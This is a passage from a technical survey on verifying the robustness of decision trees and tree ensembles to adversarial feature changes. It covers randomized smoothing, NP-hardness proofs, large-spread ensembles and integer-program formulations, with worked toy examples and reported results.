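The fourth change does not affect the plain tree's output, because an input that has gone to the x3 side is never tested on x2. It still lowers the smoothed average, since a fifth of the noisy copies go to the x2 side. Picking the most damaging flip at each step fails here too. It flips x2 and then x3, which lowers the average to 0.6104 instead of 0.4976. Flipping x3 alone lowers the average by only 0.0432, but flipping it after x1 lowers the average by 0.1728, because four times as many noisy copies then reach x3.

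Each test has 2r + 1 options for a budget of r, so filling the table for all budgets from 0 to k means checking (k + 1)² combinations per test. For a tree with 999 tests and a budget of 10, that is about 121,000 combinations in total, which is very little computation.

Lee and colleagues' pseudocode needs a small correction. Its loops fill the table from r = 1 upwards, but the formula also uses the entries for r = 0, for instance when all the changes go to one subtree. Both loops should start at 0, where the formula gives the ordinary average. Without this correction, a program that sets the missing entries to 1 would compute worst-case values that are too high and could issue false certificates, while a program that sets them to 0 would miss valid ones.

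### How much noise to add

Both versions of the toy detector withstand one change to (1,1,1,1) and fail after two, although the smoothed one fails narrowly, with a worst average of 0.4976. With α = 0.75, that average is 0.5203, so the smoothed detector withstands two changes and fails after three.

This extra robustness can add false alarms. The attacker's best pair of flips leads to the input (0,1,0,1), which the plain tree scores at 0.4 and classifies as harmless. The detector with α = 0.75 withstands the attack because it classifies every app with those features as malicious. If such apps are usually harmless, it raises false alarms that the plain tree would not. At α = 0.5, the noisy copies don't depend on the input, so every app scores 0.6125. No attack can change a classification, but the detector can't tell malicious apps from harmless ones.

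However, *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing* (2025) reports that smoothing a random forest's output after training, which rounds off the jumps at each threshold, can substantially improve its predictions. The amount of smoothing was chosen for accuracy, without an attacker, so the result doesn't show that a forest could be smoothed enough for security without reducing accuracy.

The certificates apply only to the smoothed tree, so they guarantee nothing if an operator deploys the plain tree instead.

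### Why each feature may appear only once

In a plain tree with binary features, the recursion is still correct when a feature appears in several branches, because an input follows only one of them. In a smoothed tree, changing one feature can affect several branches at once, and the recursion counts this as a separate change in each branch.

Suppose the root tests x1 and both of its children test x2:

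| | x2 = 1 | x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| x1 = 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With α = 0.8, the input (1,1) has an average output of 0.792. Flipping x2 lowers the average at both children, from 0.78 to 0.42 and from 0.84 to 0.36, so the true average falls to 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.408. With a budget of one, the recursion allows this flip at only one of the two children, so the lowest value it finds is 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.504, and it wrongly certifies the input as safe.

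The error can also go the other way. If we swap the two scores in the bottom row, flipping x2 lowers the score when x1 = 1 and raises it when x1 = 0. The recursion then reports 0.408 for one change because it flips x2 at one child and keeps it at the other, which is impossible for a real input. The true worst case is 0.444, from flipping x1.

In both examples, the two subtrees share a feature, so the program can't solve them separately and add up the changes. Averaging causes no difficulty, since no path tests x2 twice. The recursion is exact when the subtrees share no features, because the number of changes in the whole tree is then the number in the left subtree, plus the number in the right subtree, plus one if the node's own feature changes.

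### A bound that holds for any classifier

Lee and colleagues also give a bound that uses no information about the model except its average output p at the original input. The bound is the worst result an attacker could cause for any classifier with that average.

Suppose one feature is changed and α = 0.8. The feature has its original value with probability 0.8 in noisy copies of the original input, but only 0.2 in noisy copies of the changed input. The worst case is a classifier that puts as much of its score as possible on inputs where the feature has its original value, because these become four times rarer after the change. An average of p = 0.7976 could therefore fall to 0.7976 / 4 = 0.1994.

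| Changes | Exact worst average for the toy tree | Worst average for any classifier with the same p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6536 | 0.1994 |
| 2 | 0.4976 | 0.1976 |

The toy detector is safe against one change, but the general bound can't certify this because it would require p to be above 0.875. Certifying safety against two changes would require p to be above 0.96875. The general bound is sound but not complete, while the recursion is both sound and complete for the smoothed tree.

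The general bound has the advantage of working for neural networks, whose worst case is hard to compute. The required values of p depend only on α, the number of values each feature can take and the number of changes, not on the model, so a program needs to compute them only once. For large colour photographs, computing them took Lee and colleagues about four days for each α and each number of changes, because their algorithm counts over all the features and uses very large whole numbers to avoid rounding errors. For small black-and-white images of digits, it took less than a second.

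They also measured how much the bound underestimates robustness on those digits by trying every possible change of one or two pixels against a smoothed neural network. With one pixel changed, the network was certifiably correct on 92.1% of the images according to the bound and 95.4% according to the exhaustive search. With two pixels changed, the figures were 77.4% and 92.6%.

### A test on molecules

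Lee and colleagues tested trees on the Bace dataset, where the task is to predict a biophysical property of 1,513 molecules. Each molecule has 1,024 binary features that record whether it contains certain chemical substructures. They trained a plain tree and a smoothed tree, and by tuning they chose a maximum depth of 10 for both and α = 0.8 for the smoothed one.

Lee and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive molecule scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The attacker could alter a given share of the test molecules, making up to r flips in each. They first found the worst score for each molecule, then used an integer program, an optimization with whole-number variables, to choose which molecules to alter.

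A single flip always moved the plain tree's predicted probability to 0 for a positive molecule and to 1 for a negative one. If the attacker may alter every test molecule, this gives an AUC of zero. Lee and colleagues attacked the plain tree with a greedy search and the smoothed tree with the exact recursion. This difference doesn't favour the smoothed tree, since no stronger attack could have done more damage to the plain one. They describe the smoothed tree as consistently more robust, and plot its guaranteed AUC without listing the values.

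The experiment also shows how much using the tree's structure helps. On average over the training molecules, the exact worst-case probability differed from the general bound by 0.358 with one change and 0.402 with two. Gaps this large can turn many failed certificates into valid ones.

The evidence is limited to one small dataset, and a set of flipped features may not correspond to any molecule that can exist. Lee and colleagues published the code for their image experiments but offer the tree code only on request.

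The single-use restriction also severely constrains a tree of this depth. The printed training routine extends every branch to the maximum depth, and a full tree of depth 10 has 1,023 tests. Only 1,024 features are available, so the 512 tests on the lowest level must use all but one of the last 513 features, however uninformative those are. The routine chooses each test by weighting every training molecule by the probability that a noisy copy of it reaches the node. All the molecules therefore influence every test, which may partly make up for the shortage of useful features near the leaves.

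### Other kinds of noise

With α = 0.8, a noisy copy of a molecule has about 205 of its 1,024 features flipped. If the original molecule's path has ten tests, the copy has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of following it to the same leaf. The other leaves therefore supply about 89% of the weight in the average.

When most features are 0, flipping every feature with the same probability adds many false traits for each real one it removes. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* describes an alternative by Bojchevski and colleagues, in which ones and zeros flip with different probabilities. The tree recursion can also use this noise if the weights at each node depend on whether the feature is 0 or 1.

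Randomized ablation hides features instead of flipping them. As *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes it, the method keeps a small random set of features in each copy of the input and marks the others as switched off. Changing a feature can affect the prediction only on copies that keep that feature. If each copy keeps 50 of 1,024 features, one change can affect at most 4.9% of the copies, so it cannot overturn a class with more than 54.9% of the votes. Like the general bound above, this guarantee does not depend on the model.

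### Smoothing many stumps without sampling

The single-tree recursion does not cover ensembles. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) computes the smoothed output exactly for many stumps. It deals mainly with numerical features, with random noise added to each value. The method groups all the stumps that test the same feature. Since the noise on each feature is independent, the groups' outputs are independent too, so a program can add them one at a time while keeping only the probability of each possible total.

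Suppose one group votes 1 with probability 0.8, another votes 1 with probability 0.9, and each votes 0 otherwise. Their total is 0 with probability 0.02, 1 with probability 0.26 and 2 with probability 0.72. With 500 such groups, there are 501 totals to track instead of 2^500 combinations of votes. For stumps with fractional scores, Horváth and colleagues round each score to a grid, usually of 100 steps, to keep the number of totals small.

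The result is the exact probability p that the ensemble predicts the right class on a noisy input. A standard formula that holds for any classifier then converts p into a certified distance. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the certified L2 distance is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The method therefore computes the average exactly but, unlike Lee and colleagues' method for a tree, does not trace the attacker's best changes through the model.

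Computing p exactly still helps considerably. Even if 100,000 random copies all give the same class, sampling can establish with 99.9% confidence only that p is above about 0.99993, which limits the certified distance to about 3.8σ. In one experiment on images of the digits 1 and 5, the exact method increased the average certified distance by 33.1% over sampling with 100,000 copies. In another, on the digits 2 and 6, Horváth and colleagues certified 89.6% of the test images at an L2 distance of 0.8, compared with 23.0% for the earlier method of Wang and colleagues. The two groups also trained their stumps differently, so the improvement does not come from the certificate alone.

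Horváth and colleagues handle categorical features without noise. Each feature has its own stump with a score for every category, so changing it shifts the total by an amount that does not depend on the other features. A program finds the worst r changes by ranking the features by their largest harmful shift and taking the top r. Horváth and colleagues also restrict each category's score to either 0.375 or 0.625, because unrestricted scores made the worst case much worse while improving ordinary accuracy only slightly.

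They tested this on census data with eight categorical and six numerical features, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table gives the percentage certifiably correct, averaged over the two classes:

| Categorical features changed | No numerical change | L2 distance 0.5 | L2 distance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5 | 68.1 | 48.7 |
| 1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 34.3 |
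| 2 | 51.4 | 37.5 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 36.7 | 24.1 | 10.3 |

A model that always gave the same answer would get 50% in every cell, since no attack could change its output. Compared with that baseline, the certificates are informative for one categorical change but have almost no value for two.

More recent work still treats mixed data as difficult. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the general bound to inputs with both continuous and discrete parts. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also applies smoothing to boosted trees, and reports certified accuracies of 74% and 80% on two datasets without training on noisy data. But its certified L2 distances are at most 0.15, and flipping a binary feature changes it by 1, so the certificates don't cover any flips. The paper leaves noise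 designed for discrete features to future work.

Horváth and colleagues show that their method also works for deeper trees, as long as no two trees in the ensemble test the same feature. A single tree may test a feature repeatedly, because the program needs only the probability of reaching each leaf box and does not divide a budget between subtrees. Ordinary random forests and boosted ensembles rarely meet this condition, since their trees usually share features.

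## Why several trees together are harder, and which cases stay easy

Two stumps show why the method for one tree does not work for an ensemble. The first stump gives +2 if x1 = 1 and −1 if x1 = 0, and the second does the same with x2. The input (1,1) scores 4, and the predicted class is +1 whenever the total is positive. If the attacker may change one feature, each stump's worst case is −1, and these add up to −2. But changing one feature affects only one stump, so the lowest score the attacker can reach is −1 + 2 = 1, and the attack fails.

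### One budget and one input

The sum of −2 is wrong because it uses the same change twice. Adding the separate worst cases can also give the wrong answer for a different reason, even when the budget is unlimited. Suppose both stumps test x1, but the second has its scores swapped, so that it gives −1 if x1 = 1 and +2 if x1 = 0. The separate worst cases again add up to −2, but every input scores 1, because the two leaves that give −1 need opposite values of x1.

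Calzavara and colleagues give a numerical example with three trees that vote. The input has x1 = 11, and the attacker can change this value by up to 2. One tree votes wrongly only if x1 falls to 10 or below, another only if it rises above 12, and no change the attacker can make causes the third to vote wrongly. The attacker can make either of the first two trees vote wrongly, but not both at once, so the majority stays correct.

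Both errors make the ensemble look weaker than it is. Adding up the separate worst cases amounts to giving each tree its own attacker, with a full budget and a separate copy of the input, and a real attacker can't do better than that. So if the sum is still on the right side of the threshold, the input is safe. The test is sound but not complete, because it can fail to certify an input that is safe.

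An exact method has to consider tuples made up of one leaf from each tree. A tuple is valid if its leaves' boxes overlap, so that a single input can reach all of them. It requires one change for each feature whose current value lies outside the overlap. The worst-case value is the lowest total score among the valid tuples that require at most k changes. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are about 3 × 10^150 tuples.

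### Turning a logic problem into an ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input with a positive score is NP-complete for tree ensembles. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three parts joined by "or", such as "x1 or not x2 or x3". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

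For a list of m clauses, the construction is as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a feature, and xi > 0.5 means that the variable is true.
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables one after another.
3. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. The leaf at the end of that path has the score −m.
4. All the other leaves have the score 1.

If the formula has 13 clauses, the tree for the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3" outputs −13 when x1 is false, x2 is true and x3 is false. Otherwise it outputs 1.

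If an input makes all the clauses true, every tree gives 1 and the total is m. If any clause is false, its tree gives −m and the other m − 1 trees give at most 1 each, so the total is at most −1. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the clauses can all be true together.

The conversion is quick, since each clause needs only three tests and four leaves. A fast method for finding positive inputs would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a proposed input takes only one run of the ensemble, so the problem is in NP.

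To turn this into an evasion problem, we can start from any input. If its score is positive, the clauses can all be true and the question is answered. Otherwise its class is −1, and an attacker who may change every feature can evade the ensemble exactly when the clauses can all be true. Since the budget does not restrict this attacker, the problem is hard entirely because all the trees must receive the same input, and that remains true under any other distance.

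These trees have three levels of tests. Wang and colleagues state the hardness result for trees with two or more levels, and a similar construction using MAX-2-SAT supports this. MAX-2-SAT is the problem of deciding whether at least K clauses from a list can be true together, where each clause has only two parts. It is also NP-complete. If each tree gives 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one, the question becomes whether the total can reach K.

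### What this means for trained models

NP-completeness makes a polynomial-time method for all ensembles very unlikely, but some cases are still easy. If the number of trees is fixed, a program can try every combination of one leaf per tree in polynomial time, though the exponent grows with the number of trees. If the budget is fixed and the features are binary, it can try every allowed set of flips, also in polynomial time. With binary features, the problem is therefore hard only when both the number of trees and the budget can grow.

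Kantchelian and colleagues also point out that ensembles from ordinary training may be easy to evade in practice. A certificate has to rule out every evasion, and no known form of proof for this is always short.

Some inputs take far longer to verify than others, even on the same forest. Calzavara and colleagues ran SILVA, an exact verifier for L-infinity attackers, on a random forest of 101 trees that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s. On a test set of about 4,200 images, SILVA left 434 undecided with a limit of one second per image, 190 with one minute, and 166 (about 4%) with ten minutes.

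The difficulty also varies between datasets. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, report that SILVA took 3 seconds for 500 digit images and 3,448 seconds for 500 clothing images, each at the largest L-infinity limit they tried. They have no clear explanation for the speed on digits, except that some cases of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, study the related problem of how sensitive an ensemble's output is to particular features. They prove that this problem is also NP-hard, but their algorithm, which can give up some precision for speed, still gives useful results on standard boosted ensembles.

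### Stumps with a budget of changes

The worst-case prediction of an ensemble of stumps is easy to compute under L0, however many stumps there are. The method of Wang and colleagues first groups the stumps that test the same feature, because they must all receive the same value.

Suppose two stumps test x1, which is currently 4. One gives 0.6 if x1 > 2 and −0.2 otherwise. The other gives −0.1 if x1 > 5 and 0.4 otherwise. Together they give:

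| Value of x1 | First stump | Second stump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 < x1 ≤ 5 (current) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| x1 > 5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The attacker can cause a drop of at most 0.8 by changing x1. The two stumps' separate drops add up to 1.3, but achieving both would require x1 to go down and up at the same time.

After this step, each feature has one number, its largest possible drop. As with a single weighted sum, the attacker does best by sorting the features by drop and changing the top k. If the ensemble's score is 1.0 and the drops are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, one change lowers the score to 0.2 and two lower it to −0.3, so the smallest evasion takes two changes. Apart from grouping the stumps, the main work is sorting, which takes time proportional to d log d for d features.

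Wang and colleagues used this method to measure the damage from a single change. Each of their ensembles had 20 stumps, trained to withstand L-infinity attacks. The verified error is the share of test inputs that the ensemble misclassifies or the method cannot certify. Because the method is complete, a successful evasion exists for every correctly classified input it fails to certify.

| Dataset | Verified error with one change | Average number of changes withstood |
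|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 95.62% | 0.04 |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 16.35% | 2.09 |
| MNIST, 1 vs. 5 | 4.50% | 3.33 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 26.43% | 1.22 |

On the two medical datasets, the attacker can make the ensemble misclassify almost every input by changing one feature. A model that always predicted the more common of the two classes would do better, since it would be wrong on at most half the inputs under any attack. Under an L1 limit, the same breast-cancer ensemble had a verified error of only 10.94%. The image ensembles probably do better because they spread their score over more features.

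### Stumps when changes have different prices

Sorting works under L0 because every change uses one unit of the budget. Under L1 or L2, moving a feature to a distant threshold uses more of the budget than moving it to a near one. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for every Lp distance with p strictly between 0 and infinity.

The proof starts from the knapsack problem. There are T items, each with weight wi and value vi, and the question is whether some set of them weighs at most C and is worth at least D in total. Each item gets its own feature and stump. The stump's threshold is wi^(1/p) away from the feature's current value, and crossing it lowers the score by vi. The total score starts at D, and the attacker's Lp limit is C^(1/p).

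An Lp limit restricts the sum of the p-th powers of the changes. Crossing the threshold for item i adds wi to that sum, and the total may not exceed C. The attacker can therefore bring the score down from D to zero exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. (The printed proof is loose about inputs exactly at a threshold and scores of exactly zero, which small adjustments to the numbers can fix.)

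No two of these stumps test the same feature, so some input reaches every possible combination of their leaves. The problem is hard only because changes to all the features share one budget, whereas the 3-SAT construction was hard because the leaves chosen in different trees had to be consistent with a single input. The difficulty disappears under L-infinity, where changing one feature leaves the full budget available for the others. It also disappears when the features are binary, because every flip then counts equally toward any Lp distance.

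Knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers are large or need many digits of precision. Wang and colleagues therefore round distances to a grid, always in the attacker's favour, and fill in a table of the lowest score for each budget. On the five datasets, this was 40 to 120 times as fast as an exact solver under L1, and the verified errors were at most 0.1 percentage points higher.

### Trees that share no features

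The worst case for several deeper trees stays easy to compute under L0 if no two trees test the same feature. The recursion for a single tree gives Vt(s), the lowest score of tree t with at most s changes. The only remaining step is to divide the budget of changes between the trees.

Write Wt(b) for the lowest total score of the first t trees with at most b changes. With no trees, the total is 0. After that,

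Wt(b) = the smallest value of Wt−1(b − s) + Vt(s) over s = 0, 1, …, b.

Here s is the number of changes allocated to tree t. As with the subtrees of a smoothed tree, the formula is exact because each change affects only one part, so the worst inputs for the separate trees can be combined into a single input.

For example, suppose we add a second tree to the toy detector and keep the input (1,1,1,1). The second tree tests different features from the first, and its worst-case scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 for budgets 0 to 3.

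| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy detector alone | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second tree alone | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Changes spent on each tree | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

An attacker who can make one change should use it on the toy detector, and one who can make two should use both on the second tree. As with a single tree, the program has to keep the results for every budget. This still takes little computation, since combining the tables for 500 trees and a budget of 10 takes 33,000 additions.

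Attacking the trees in order of how much damage each allows can miss the worst case. Suppose the attacker may change four features and there are three trees. Three changes lower tree A's score by 9, two others lower tree B's by 5, and another two lower tree C's by 5. Fewer changes have no effect on a tree's score. Tree A allows the largest drop, both in total and per change (3 against 2.5), but attacking it leaves only one change, which is too few for B or C. Attacking B and C instead lowers the total score by 10.

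| Largest total drop | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Trees A and B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Trees A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

If the ensemble's score is 9.5, the sorted attack lowers it to 0.5 but the best attack lowers it to −0.5, so a verifier that relied on sorting would issue a false certificate.

Sorting the trees by how many changes each one takes to fool works if they have equal votes, because each fooled tree then counts the same. The attacker needs a majority and should choose the trees that take the fewest changes. If five trees need 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 changes, the attacker needs at least four changes in total, which are enough to fool the first three trees.

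### Large-spread ensembles

Most trained ensembles reuse features across trees, but Calzavara and colleagues describe a way to allow some reuse while keeping the calculation easy. They call an ensemble large-spread if any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the attacker's limit.

A feature can move by at most k in either direction, so its possible values span a range of width 2k. This range can't contain thresholds from two different trees. If k is 2, for example, thresholds at 12 and 17 are far enough apart. An attacker can cross only the first from 14, only the second from 16, and neither from 15. For any input, each feature can therefore affect the path in at most one tree, so attacks on different trees never interfere.

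Under L0, a large-spread ensemble is one whose trees share no features. An attacker can change a feature by any amount, so no gap between thresholds is wide enough for two trees to use the same feature. The formula gives the same result, because the L0 distance between two single numbers is at most 1 and so can't exceed 2k when k is at least 1.

The sorting method verifies ensembles with equal votes in polynomial time under every Lp distance. Calzavara and colleagues show that verifying boosted ensembles takes linear time under L-infinity. The budget isn't shared there either, so adding up the separate worst cases gives the exact answer, although it failed for the two stumps at the start. For L0 they use a table over the budgets from 0 to k, much like the one above, and for the distances in between they use the same table with rounded distances.

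Restricting the thresholds can reduce accuracy. In the earlier work on voting, accuracy fell by at most 0.03 in most cases, but it fell from 0.98 to 0.88 on the malware dataset REWEMA for forests of 101 trees, and from 0.94 to 0.85 on the spam dataset Webspam. Boosted ensembles lose less accuracy, probably because each new tree can correct the errors of the previous ones. The following results are for boosted ensembles and an attacker who may change three features. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed attack.

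| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Webspam | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.79 |

The ranges and the unknown value come from timeouts. On Webspam, an exact solver timed out after ten seconds on more than 90% of the inputs. Calzavara and colleagues also trained an ordinary Webspam model the same size as the large-spread one. Verification on 500 inputs took 902 seconds for the ordinary model and 2 seconds for the large-spread one.

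The condition has to hold only for the features that the attacker can change. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues use this on two Twitter spam datasets in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, the published version of the paper. Enforcing the condition on 8 of 15 features lowered accuracy by 0.01 on one dataset, and enforcing it on 4 of 25 features left accuracy unchanged to two decimal places on the other. A defender who knows which features are easy to fake can therefore get fast verification with little loss of accuracy.

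### Is the L0 case really NP-hard?

Calzavara and colleagues also state that verifying large-spread boosted ensembles is NP-hard for every Lp distance except L-infinity, including L0. This conflicts with their table method, which is fast under L0. They call the method pseudo-polynomial because the problem sets no limit on the budget k. But a budget larger than the number of features the trees test doesn't help the attacker, so the program can cap k at that number, which is never larger than the number of tests in the ensemble.

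For each budget, the table method visits every leaf once. The total work is therefore at most roughly the square of the number of nodes, which is polynomial in the size of the model. The problem can be NP-hard only if every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time.

The error is in how the proof encodes its numbers. The proof starts from the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target G. For L0, it turns each number s into a tree with s tests in a chain, each on a new feature. The attacker has to change all s features to reach the last leaf, which raises the score by s. With a budget of G changes, the attacker can raise the score by G exactly when some of the numbers add up to G. For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 11, the attacker changes all the features in the chains for 3 and 8.

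This reasoning is correct, but the trees can be enormous. The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write down, while its chain has a million tests. A list of 100 numbers with 30 digits each fits on a page or two, but each chain would need at least 10^29 tests. An NP-hardness proof needs a conversion that runs in time polynomial in the number of digits, and this conversion doesn't. Limiting the proof to numbers small enough to write out as chains wouldn't help, because subset sum is easy for those numbers.

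Calzavara and colleagues argue that the conversion doesn't need to write out every leaf, since only one leaf in each tree matters. But omitting leaves would require a compressed description of the model, such as "a chain of 10^29 tests", and trained trees aren't described that way. The published version has the same proof. For ordinary trees that share no features, exact verification under L0 takes polynomial time.

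The hardness claim holds for distances strictly between L0 and L-infinity. The knapsack construction of Wang and colleagues proves it, because its stumps share no features and so form a large-spread ensemble. The large numbers in this construction are thresholds and scores, which take only a few digits each to write.

### When trees share a few features

The table method also works when the trees share only a few features. Suppose the features are binary and s of them appear in more than one tree. A program can try all 2^s settings of these shared features. For each setting, it subtracts the changes that setting requires from the budget and removes the tests whose results are now fixed. The remaining trees share no features, so the table gives the exact worst case for that setting. Ten shared features require at most 1,024 tables, and fewer if the budget is small.

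Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees from a standard random forest trained on their datasets violated the large-spread condition, because the trees reused the same important features and often the same thresholds. They also proved that deciding whether a given forest contains a large-spread subset of a chosen size is NP-hard. Their training method therefore moves thresholds apart as well as discarding trees. For a forest already in use that can't be altered this way, an exact answer usually requires a general solver, such as one for integer programs.

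## Finding the smallest evasion of an ensemble with an integer program

An integer program is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such problems are often much faster than the worst case suggests. Kantchelian and colleagues, who proved that evading an ensemble is NP-hard, also expressed the search for the smallest evasion as an integer program. For the earlier example of 100 trees with 32 leaves each, the program has at most 3,100 variables for tests and 3,200 for leaves, compared with about 3 × 10^150 leaf tuples. If the solver finishes, the evasion it returns is provably the smallest.

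### Variables for tests and leaves

The program represents the altered input x′ by the results of the tests. Each distinct test, written as x < τ, has a variable p that is 1 if x′ passes the test and 0 otherwise. Each leaf has a variable l that is 1 if x′ reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise.

Trees that contain the same test share one test variable, so the program gives every tree the same input. For example, an attacker can't give two stumps opposite values of x1, because p would have to be 0 and 1 at once.

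The constraints are as follows:

1. If a feature has several thresholds, passing the test for a lower one implies passing the test for every higher one. A value below 2 is also below 4, so the variable for x < 2 can't exceed the variable for x < 4.
2. The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
3. At each test, the variables of the leaves on the "pass" side add up to at most p, and those on the "fail" side add up to at most 1 − p.
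4. The total score, in which each leaf's score is multiplied by its leaf variable, must be on the other side of the classification threshold.

Only the test variables need to be declared as integers. Once they are all 0 or 1, each test on the way down a tree forces the variables of the leaves on one side to 0. A single leaf remains, and its variable must be 1, so the solver never has to try out values for the leaf variables.

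### The program for the toy detector

The toy detector has one test per feature, and the original input is (1,1,1,1). The variable pi is 1 if x′i < 0.5, which here means that the attacker has flipped xi. The variables l1 to l5 stand for the leaves with scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The program is to minimize p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 under these constraints:

| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| l1 + l2 + l3 + l4 + l5 = 1 | The input reaches one leaf |
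| l3 + l4 + l5 = p1 = 1 − (l1 + l2) | Test on x1 |
| l2 ≤ p2 ≤ 1 − l1 | Test on x2 |
| l4 + l5 ≤ p3 ≤ 1 − l3 | Test on x3 |
| l5 ≤ p4 ≤ 1 − l4 | Test on x4 |
| 0.9 l1 + 0.6 l2 + 0.7 l3 + 0.4 l4 + 0.1 l5 ≤ 0.5 | The class changes |

Each p is 0 or 1, and each l is between 0 and 1. The line for x1 has equals signs because every leaf is on one side or the other of the root.

We can check the optimum by hand. If p1 = 0, then l3, l4 and l5 are all 0, and the score is at least 0.6, which is too high. So p1 = 1, and l1 and l2 are 0. If p3 = 0, then l4 and l5 are 0 as well, and the score is 0.7. So p3 = 1, and every evasion takes at least two changes. Setting p2 = p4 = 0 then gives l4 = 1 and a score of 0.4. The smallest evasion flips x1 and x3, as the recursion found.

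Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the program with a four-leaf tree. The tree's caption gives the third leaf a score of +1, but the printed constraint uses −1. The smallest evasion is one change with either score.

### How a solver searches

A solver begins by letting the test variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve. The optimum of this relaxed problem can't be larger than the true one, so it is a lower bound. For the toy detector, the bound is 1.4. The relaxed solution puts a weight of 0.8 on the leaf with score 0.6 and 0.2 on the leaf with score 0.1, for a total score of exactly 0.5. A real input can't be split between leaves like this, but the number of changes must be a whole number, so the bound of 1.4 proves that at least two are necessary.

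When the lower bound is too weak to give the answer, the solver picks a fractional variable and solves the problem once with the variable at 0 and once with it at 1. In the toy program, setting p1 = 0 leaves no solution, and setting p1 = 1 raises the lower bound to 1.67. The solver keeps splitting and discards every branch whose lower bound is at least the size of the smallest evasion found so far. This method, called branch and bound, can take exponentially long.

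The way the constraints are written affects the amount of splitting. In the toy program, the two constraints l4 ≤ p3 and l5 ≤ p3 could replace l4 + l5 ≤ p3 without changing the whole-number solutions. But if l4 and l5 are both 0.5, the separate constraints allow p3 = 0.5, while the combined one requires p3 = 1. The combined constraint therefore gives tighter lower bounds.

### Numerical features and other distances

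For a numerical feature, the test variables show which interval the altered value lies in. Suppose a feature has the value 5 and the ensemble compares it with 2, 4 and 8. Write q2, q4 and q8 for the three test variables. The order constraint q2 ≤ q4 ≤ q8 leaves only four of the eight possible settings:

| New value | q2 | q4 | q8 | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
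| From 2 to below 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 4 to below 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 or above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

Each distance is a weighted sum of the test variables plus a constant. The L0 column equals 1 − q8 + q4, the L1 column equals 3 − 3q8 + q4 + 2q2, and the squared L2 column equals 9 − 9q8 + q4 + 8q2. The objective adds these expressions over all features. It is linear even for L2, because the squared distance to each interval is a constant that can be computed in advance.

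L-infinity needs one more variable, b, which must be at least as large as the change to each feature. The solver then minimizes b.

### Unequal costs, categories and a fixed budget

Some features are harder to change than others, so Kantchelian and colleagues allow each feature its own weight. The objective for the toy detector becomes c1p1 + c2p2 + c3p3 + c4p4. Every evasion of this detector has to flip x1 and x3, so the weights don't affect which attack is best, but they change its objective value to c1 + c3. Fixing a feature's variable prevents the attacker from changing that feature at all. For example, the toy program has no solution when p3 = 0.

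When K binary columns represent a categorical feature, the program can also require that exactly one of them be 1. Each column's test variable is 1 when the column is 0, so the K test variables must add up to K − 1. Switching category changes two columns, so giving each column a weight of one half makes the objective count the switch as a single change.

To find the worst score for a fixed budget k, the solver minimizes the total score, with a limit of k changes in place of the class constraint. For the toy detector with k = 2, the worst score is 0.4. To check only whether an evasion with at most k changes exists, the solver uses both the class constraint and the limit on changes, with no objective.

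A fixed budget of k feature changes also makes the program smaller. The attacker cannot reach a leaf that conflicts with the original input on more than k features, so we can set its variable to 0. With k = 2, this removes the toy detector's leaf with score 0.1.

### Reading the solver's answer

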